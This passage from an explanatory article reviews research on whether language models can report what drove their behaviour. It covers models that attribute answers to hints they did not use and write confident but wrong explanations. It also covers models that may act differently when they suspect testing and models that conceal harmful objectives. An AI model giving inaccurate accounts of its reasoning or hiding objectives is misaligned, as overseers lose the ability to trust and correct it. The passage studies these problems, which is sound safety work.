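The prediction results are good evidence that training on varied influences can carry over to a new kind of influence. Written explanations improved only in the larger model. The smaller model learned to attribute its answers to the hint much more often, but it did so about as often when the hint had made no difference as when it had.

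Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether written explanations helped other models predict behaviour in new conversations. The trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. No human rater had rewarded the models for sounding convincing. The models had apparently learned to write as if they had run the experiments, without reliably knowing what the results would be.

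This may understate what the models learned. A good explanation of a long conversation might not cover the particular edit a predictor has to judge, and strong predictors do well without help. In cases with a single clear trigger, the trained models were more likely to mention it. But the same automated process produced both the training examples and the test, so Karvonen and colleagues treat this result as preliminary.

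### Motives in open-ended work

Suppose a model spends a day rewriting a company's billing software, chooses a slower but simpler design, and says it wanted the code to be easy to maintain. To check this by removing possible causes, researchers would have to repeat the day's work many times, and each run might differ for unrelated reasons. The model might also choose the same design without the request for maintainable code if a second motive was enough by itself.

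Some motives don't correspond to anything in the prompt that a researcher could remove. For example, the model might have chosen the simpler design because it suspected that someone was testing it. Karvonen and colleagues point out that developers already investigate such suspicions with tools that read a model's internal activity, although they have no known answers to check the results against. In the paper's own tests, where the answers were known, three such tools did not help an AI agent predict behaviour any better than it could from the conversation alone.

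Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a motive themselves, as Atkinson and colleagues did with preferences between products. Self-Report Fine-Tuning deals with motives closer to those that worry developers. According to *Split Personality Training*, models that learned to admit factual mistakes in simple questions also became more willing to admit to hidden, harmful objectives. This is encouraging, but a model that admits to an objective may still fail to identify which of several motives produced a particular decision. None of these methods has been shown to train models to do that in open-ended work.
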